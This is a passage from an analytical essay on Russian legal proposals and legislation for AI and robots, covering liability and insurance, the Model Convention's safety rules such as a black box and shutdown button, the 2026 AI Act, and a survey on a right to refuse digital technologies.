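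In *Civil liability insurance for harm caused by the introduction of artificial intelligence* (2024), Petr Battakhov and Julia Ovchinnikova, of the same institute as Naumov, identified several gaps in the legislation. It does not define clearly enough who is liable, although several specialists usually contribute to an AI system. This matters because a liability policy, whoever buys it, pays only if the person it covers is liable. If the courier firm insured itself and a court held the developer liable, the policy would not help the pedestrian. Battakhov and Ovchinnikova also expected causation to be hard to prove. They objected to each regime's programme setting the insured event, the sum and the payment procedure, and wanted the statute to set these terms. This seems right for compulsory insurance, since a victim's protection should not depend on which experiment injured her.

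Outside these regimes, proposals have mostly concerned how to divide liability. In a July 2025 presentation, *Possible Directions for Insuring the Risks of Using AI Technologies*, Dmitry Chugunov made the developer responsible for flaws in algorithms, training and security, the integrator for setting the system up correctly, and the user for supervising it. Ivanova and colleagues would vary liability according to whether the robot is fully or partly autonomous and whether it works alone or with a person. This would separate a delivery robot that steers itself from one that a courier helps to guide, but it does not determine who pays when the robot works alone. Bogustov (2026), in *Trends in the Development of Tort Law and CIS Model Legislation on Artificial Intelligence*, asks more broadly whether harm by AI needs fundamentally new liability mechanisms.

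A government bill published in March 2026 would have based liability on fault. Developers, operators and service owners would have been liable for defects they could have found with reasonable care, according to the law firm BGP's *The AI Law in Russia* (2026). An operator that had paid a victim could have recovered the money from a developer at fault. The 2016 draft did not set out this order of payment. But operators would not have been liable for hidden defects, so if nobody could have discovered the faulty brake, the pedestrian would have had nobody to sue under the bill's own rules. The manufacturer would have had to pay under the 2016 draft, and the courier firm under Article 1079.

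In *The Draft Law on Artificial Intelligence and Civil-Law Problems of Digitalisation* (2026), E. A. Sukhanov of Moscow State University criticised the reliance on fault and argued that the law should recognise AI technologies as sources of increased danger. This is quite reasonable for a delivery robot, but applying it to all AI would put a translation program in the same category as a lorry.

According to Denuo, a presidential council on civil legislation objected that parts of the bill contradicted the Civil Code, and the Duma then dropped the liability rules before adopting the bill in July. Outside an experimental regime, the pedestrian would therefore still have to persuade a court that a pavement robot is a source of increased danger. If she failed, the courier firm could avoid paying by proving that it was not at fault.

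## Setting safety rules and the order of legislation

The 2016 draft has very few safety rules, which aim to prevent harm rather than decide who pays for it afterwards. It bans devices and functions in civilian robots that are plainly intended to harm people, and leaves most other requirements to a later statute. The Model Convention by Neznamov and Naumov consists mostly of safety rules. They apply to all robots, however dangerous or autonomous, and to anyone who funds, designs, makes, owns or uses them.

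### What makers and users would have to do

Under Article 9, a robot must not expose anyone to a greater risk of death or injury than the same activity would without it. Whether a robot passes therefore depends on what it replaces. The courier firm's robot will probably pass if it replaces a van, because it is lighter and slower, but it could fail if it replaces a courier on foot, who hardly ever injures anybody. The article leaves open whether a lower average risk is enough. Driverless cars, for example, might halve road deaths and still hit more cyclists than human drivers do. Even so, Article 9 is probably the most useful rule in the Convention, because it can be tested with accident figures and does not demand perfect safety.

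The test in Article 9 requires accident rates per kilometre, with and without a human driver. Fedotov, Naumov and colleagues took Russia's trials of driverless cars as a sign of high safety, partly because other road users were at fault in every accident found in a search of the media and social networks. That would not satisfy Article 9, because a car that brakes unexpectedly may get hit from behind quite often without ever being at fault.

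Article 8 forbids "intelligent robots" to harm people, or to allow harm through inaction, unless this prevents something worse. It closely follows the first of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, although the Convention's preamble warns that the public may wrongly expect developers to build those laws into every machine. What counts as harm depends on the information the robot has. A delivery robot with a broken sensor could therefore run into a pedestrian it had not detected and still comply with Article 8.

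Article 16 of the Convention requires a "black box", a continuous record of the robot's operating conditions and everything it does. If a robot hit a pedestrian, the record could show whether the brake failed. The people responsible for the robot and the authorities have access to the record, but the pedestrian would need a court or an investigator to get the data for her. The rule also covers robot vacuum cleaners, which would have to keep a permanent record of their work in people's homes. The Convention sets no storage period and leaves privacy protection to national law.

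Article 17 requires robots that physically interact with people, and that nobody directly controls, to have a "red button" for immediate or emergency shutdown on demand, but it does not specify who may demand the shutdown. Letting any passer-by press the button would allow pranksters to stop deliveries, while reserving it for the courier firm would do little to help somebody trapped under a wheel. An abrupt stop is also much safer on a pavement than on a motorway. A binding rule already existed for cars. Fedotov, Naumov and colleagues describe an amendment to the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, in force for Russia since March 2016, that allows automated driving systems if the driver can switch them off at any time. They think the driver could sit in a control centre, but the off switch would then depend on the connection to the car.

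Article 25 requires that people know they are dealing with a robot, unless the situation or the robot's purpose makes this unnecessary. A sign on the delivery robot would meet this requirement. The stricter Article 32 forbids, without exception, any interaction between a person and AI unless the person has been told and has consented. The courier firm cannot get consent from everyone its robot passes, so a literal reading would bar the robot from the pavement.

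The rules for especially dangerous robots have a similar problem. Under Article 13, this category includes medical robots, implants, highly automated vehicles and military robots. Their makers and users must presume that they are dangerous and protect them better against intruders. Article 14 adds that any potentially harmful effect on a person may occur only under another human's direct control. This makes sense for a surgical robot's scalpel, but for cars it seems to rule out driving without a human driver, which Neznamov and Naumov can hardly have intended.

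Article 31 extends the presumption of danger to all AI until somebody proves otherwise. In an interview with Realnoe Vremya, Neznamov argued that lawyers must step in if there is even a 0.000001 per cent chance that "strong AI" will destroy humanity. He also gave the example of an AI system that runs a country's power grid and fails without any hostile aim. The grid example is a better argument for the rule, because nobody could measure so tiny a probability and acting on it would justify regulating almost anything.

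Legal presumptions normally have consequences, as the presumption of fault in Article 1064 does, but the one in Article 31 has none. The article does not specify what developers must not do, what would count as proof of safety, or who would judge it. The Convention is more cautious about legal personality than the 2016 draft, since Article 29 lets robots act as persons only where national law expressly provides for it.

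Articles 34 to 37 deal with military robots. Their makers must build in limits that match international humanitarian law and that nobody can alter. Armies may not use robots to harm civilians, and must try to minimise deaths and injuries even among enemy soldiers. Responsibility for war crimes follows the rules for the people who control the robots, and states should try to treat the use of a robot as an aggravating circumstance. Together with Article 14, these articles would seem to ban weapons that choose and attack human targets by themselves. It is hard to imagine how the built-in limits would work, because humanitarian law requires commanders to weigh expected civilian losses against military advantage, and no fixed setting can do that for every attack.

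The Convention is not binding. Under Article 38, companies and other users may declare that they follow all or part of it, and there is no court, inspector or penalty to enforce it. Neznamov told Realnoe Vremya that the aim was to bring together most people's views on how to deal with robots, and that he did not expect the United Nations to adopt the text unchanged. That excuses some of the loose wording, but a manufacturer could still promise to follow Article 9 and choose whichever comparison suited its product.

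The sources found do not show whether the State Duma committee that planned to consider the Convention in 2018 did so. Its chairman, Sergei Zhigarev, had said the text would go to the Duma after a broad public discussion. *What is "Regulatory Path" for Russia?* (Neznamov, Chache and Churilova, 2025) mentions the Duma's "announced intention" but no outcome, and describes the Convention as an attempt to start a discussion. Neznamov was one of the Convention's two authors and would presumably have mentioned a vote.

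### The four-stage plan

Arkhipov and Naumov ended their 2017 paper with a plan for legislation in four stages. The state would first settle its priorities, assess the country's technical capacity and adopt a concept for developing robotics that included a part on law. Parliament would then pass a framework statute, perhaps called "On Robotics in the Russian Federation". The statute would classify robots, set out the rights and duties of manufacturers, sellers, possessors and users, provide for the registration of models and define which robots are sources of increased danger. Parliament would next pass a package of amendments to existing laws, including the Civil and Criminal Codes and the laws on consumer protection, road safety and health care. Finally, ministries would revise their by-laws and technical regulations.

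The concept would settle whether Russia wanted delivery robots on its pavements, and the framework statute would put them in a class. An amendment to the road safety law could then decide whether a delivery robot counts as a vehicle or a pedestrian, and a by-law could set its top speed. Arkhipov and Naumov considered by-laws extremely important because only they turn general rules into procedures.

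Their own draft, which amends only the Civil Code, starts at the third stage. It shows why they wanted a framework first, since a court could not apply half of the chapter on robot-agents without the robotics statute, which they were still writing.

Neznamov and Naumov also wrote an article on a strategy for regulating robotics and cyber-physical systems. According to Neznamov and colleagues, Dentons carried out a comprehensive study of the subject in 2018 for a centre at the Skolkovo Foundation.

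The main argument against starting with a framework is that lawmakers know least at the beginning. Naumov, Chekhovskaya and colleagues made this point themselves in 2021. They warned of a "risk that not all risks have been identified" and found that advance regulation works badly when nobody yet understands the technology's risks or direction. They suggested dealing with the obvious risks first and continuing to study the rest. This differs considerably from the 2017 paper, which argued that lawmakers who waited for mass harm would be too late.

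By 2024 Naumov had moved further from the plan, at least for driverless vehicles. He, Fedotov and colleagues wrote that legal experiments suit driverless vehicles better than piecemeal changes to dozens of federal laws, because trials in 38 regions would give developers data from different climates and road conditions. The article does not address the fact that pedestrians in those regions take part in the trial without having agreed to it, or that the rules can differ from one programme to the next.

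### Russian policy from 2019 to 2026

Russia began roughly as Arkhipov and Naumov had proposed. In October 2019 President Vladimir Putin approved a national AI strategy for the period to 2030. In August 2020 the government adopted a Concept for regulating AI and robotics until 2024, which set out principles for future laws but was not itself a law.

Some of the Concept's principles are very close to the Convention's. The Concept says the state should generally restrict systems that can deliberately harm people on their own initiative, which is similar to Article 7 of the Convention. It also says humans should keep control as far as the system's required autonomy allows. The similarity does not show that officials borrowed from the Convention, because Neznamov and Naumov had collected many of its rules from earlier proposals around the world.

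The Convention and the Concept take opposite positions on the burden of proof. The Convention presumes that AI is dangerous, while the Concept says that the use of AI or robots does not in itself justify restrictions, which should apply only where there is a high risk of harm. It describes the main purpose of regulation as encouraging the technology. The Concept also finds no need for radical changes to liability. It recommends gradual work on liability without fault, insurance and compensation funds, and leaves the most disputed questions open.

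The government then skipped the framework statute. By 2025, 16 experimental regimes were running under a 2020 law, mostly in transport and health care, according to Neznamov and colleagues. They also list new rules on registering medical software, a 2023 law on recommendation algorithms and a programme for 131 technical standards. Much of the third and fourth stages therefore went ahead without the second. They judge the result favourably, calling it a "hybrid" of law, ethics and technical standards, and estimate that the authorities had carried out more than half of the Concept by the time it expired at the end of 2024. All three work for Sberbank, a large AI developer, so they have an interest in rules that favour developers.

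Discussion of a general law resumed in 2025, and in March 2026 the Ministry of Digital Development published a broad draft. It distinguished developers, operators, service owners and users (Soloviova, 2026, *Draft Law on AI Technology Regulation*). Operators of critical infrastructure would have had to log incidents and disconnect an AI system at once if it threatened to cause harm. These duties resemble the black box and the red button, but they applied to far fewer systems. People would also have had a right to know when AI made an autonomous decision affecting their rights.

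According to MV Legal's *Russia Unveils New AI Bill*, developers, operators and service owners could have avoided the draft's fault-based liability only by proving that they had taken exhaustive measures to prevent the harm. A court might have read "exhaustive" so strictly that almost nobody met the standard.

Little of this survived in the much narrower text that the Duma passed on 8 July 2026 and the president signed on 26 July. *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (Pepeliaev Group, 2026) points out that the first version had covered the whole AI market. The Act's 13 articles cover only large foundation models, which are general-purpose programs with at least a billion parameters that can serve as the basis for other software. *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma* (Thotahewage and Tarasenko, 2026) gives YandexGPT, ChatGPT and DeepSeek as examples.

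The Act offers state support to two categories of model from Russian developers. "Sovereign" models must be entirely Russian-made, while "national" ones may include foreign components under an open licence. Both must comply with Russian law and "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values". The government may designate areas where only these models are allowed. Most of the Act took effect on 1 September 2026, and the government's power to require Russian models takes effect on 1 March 2027. Some existing systems have a transition period until September 2032.

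The Act has the form of the second-stage framework law but does almost nothing that Arkhipov and Naumov wanted from one, because it does not classify robots or create a register of them, and the Duma had dropped the liability rules. The Act does not cover a delivery robot with a small navigation program. If the robot ran on a large foundation model, the Act would apply to the model but would not set a speed limit for the robot or specify who must be able to stop it.

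Putin signed two companion laws at the same time, according to Sputnik's *Putin Signs Russian Law on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). One lets people label audio and video made with large models and requires big platforms to provide technical support for this. The other allows developers to train sovereign and national models on copyrighted works. Lawyers expected the first by-laws in the autumn. Amendments and by-laws commonly follow a general law in any field, so the resemblance to the start of the third stage is not evidence that anyone was following the 2017 plan. No public comment by Naumov on the Act has turned up.

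### The right to refuse digital technologies

In later work on safety, Naumov and his co-authors want the law to let people refuse digital technologies without losing any other rights. Fedotov, Naumov and colleagues trace the idea to a religious movement of the early 2000s whose members feared that taxpayer numbers were the mark of the Antichrist. In 2006 the state let private individuals leave the number off their tax returns. Naumov and his colleagues regard this concession as a first step towards a general right, and he drafted a constitutional provision for that right in his 2020 doctoral thesis.

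A few rules of this kind already exist. Since September 2024, schools and universities must teach students without e-learning if they ask in writing. The law on personal data forbids basing decisions with legal effects solely on automated processing, unless the person affected has consented in writing or a federal law allows it.

The 2021 HSE report proposed rules for cases where AI does make such a decision. Suppose a bank's system turns down the florist's loan application. She would have had the right to refuse an automated decision at the outset. She would also have the right to know that AI was deciding, to find out which personal data it used, to get an explanation and to challenge the result. Naumov, Chekhovskaya and colleagues acknowledged that even developers cannot always explain a system's reasoning. They therefore proposed that opaque systems with unpredictable results should not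 decide on people's rights without special controls.

They also proposed a technical standard called "refusal to predict", under which an unsure system would have to decline to decide, or at least tell a human how confident it was. This would help with unusual applications, provided the system's confidence was a good guide to its accuracy. A system that was confidently wrong about florists would still reject their applications. The team favoured combining a list of permitted fields, such as banking, customs and health care, with general principles to determine where AI may make decisions.

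In the autumn of 2023, Fedotov, Naumov and colleagues surveyed people registering on a university website for a media law conference in Moscow. More than 200 responded, including lawyers, business people, officials and students.

| Question | Most common answer | Other answers |
|---|---|---|
| Should the law protect a choice about using driverless transport? | Yes, 72% | No, 22% |
| Should job applicants have a right to consideration by a human? | Employers may use AI but must tell applicants, 37% | Ban AI in some fields, 23%; ban it entirely, 13%; allow only certified systems, 11%; allow it without notice, 9% |
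| Should the law regulate robots that answer the phone? | They must identify themselves, 45% | Detailed rules, 42%; no, 12% |
| Should callers be able to reach a human operator? | Always, 82% | In cases set by law, 9%; only at state bodies, 6%; no, 3% |
| Should public bodies offer a non-digital option? | Always, and free of charge, 77% | In cases set by law, 16%; no, but teach digital skills, 5% |
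| Should cameras with automated analysis cover the whole city? | Only places with real threats, 42% | All but private premises, 37%; everywhere, 14%; nowhere, 5% |
| Should the law grant a general right to refuse digital technologies? | Yes, now, 54% | Yes, later, 31%; no, 12% |

The authors do not claim that the sample was representative. Respondents chose to take part, and people who attend a conference on media law probably care more about digital rights than most. The 2021 HSE report found that protecting rights and freedoms was not a central demand in Russian society. But more than half of the respondents were young or middle-aged, so discomfort with computers is unlikely to explain the results.

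The wording of the questions also matters. The authors call their question on driverless transport somewhat provocative, and they openly support the right to refuse. The recruitment question is about a right, but none of the reported answers simply grants it. The authors conclude that 87 per cent would accept recruitment software to some degree, but the four answers that allow it add up to only 80 per cent. The most reliable finding is that people want to be able to reach a human operator, because that question was simple and concerned a familiar annoyance.

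The obvious objection is cost. The article concedes that companies would have to hire and pay more staff, whereas voice assistants save them a good deal of money and handle far more calls. Businesses also complain that such rights would slow the digital economy, and that most people happily give up some rights for convenience. The survey is some evidence against the claim about convenience, but it does not answer the complaint about the digital economy, because nobody asked respondents whether they would pay more for a bank with human staff. The authors consider it ethically unacceptable for banks to move services entirely online, but they do not estimate the cost of the alternative or say who should bear it.

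A reasonable compromise would be to require a human alternative for essential services, such as benefits, health care and basic banking, and let other businesses choose. The March 2026 draft partly did this by letting people refuse AI and be served by a human, but only in cases set by the government. Thotahewage and Tarasenko mention no such right in the Act that the Duma passed.

The right has a further limit for robots, because a customer can turn down a driverless taxi but a pedestrian cannot refuse to share the street with one. The pedestrian's safety depends on rules for the taxi's makers and operators, such as Article 9 of the Convention.
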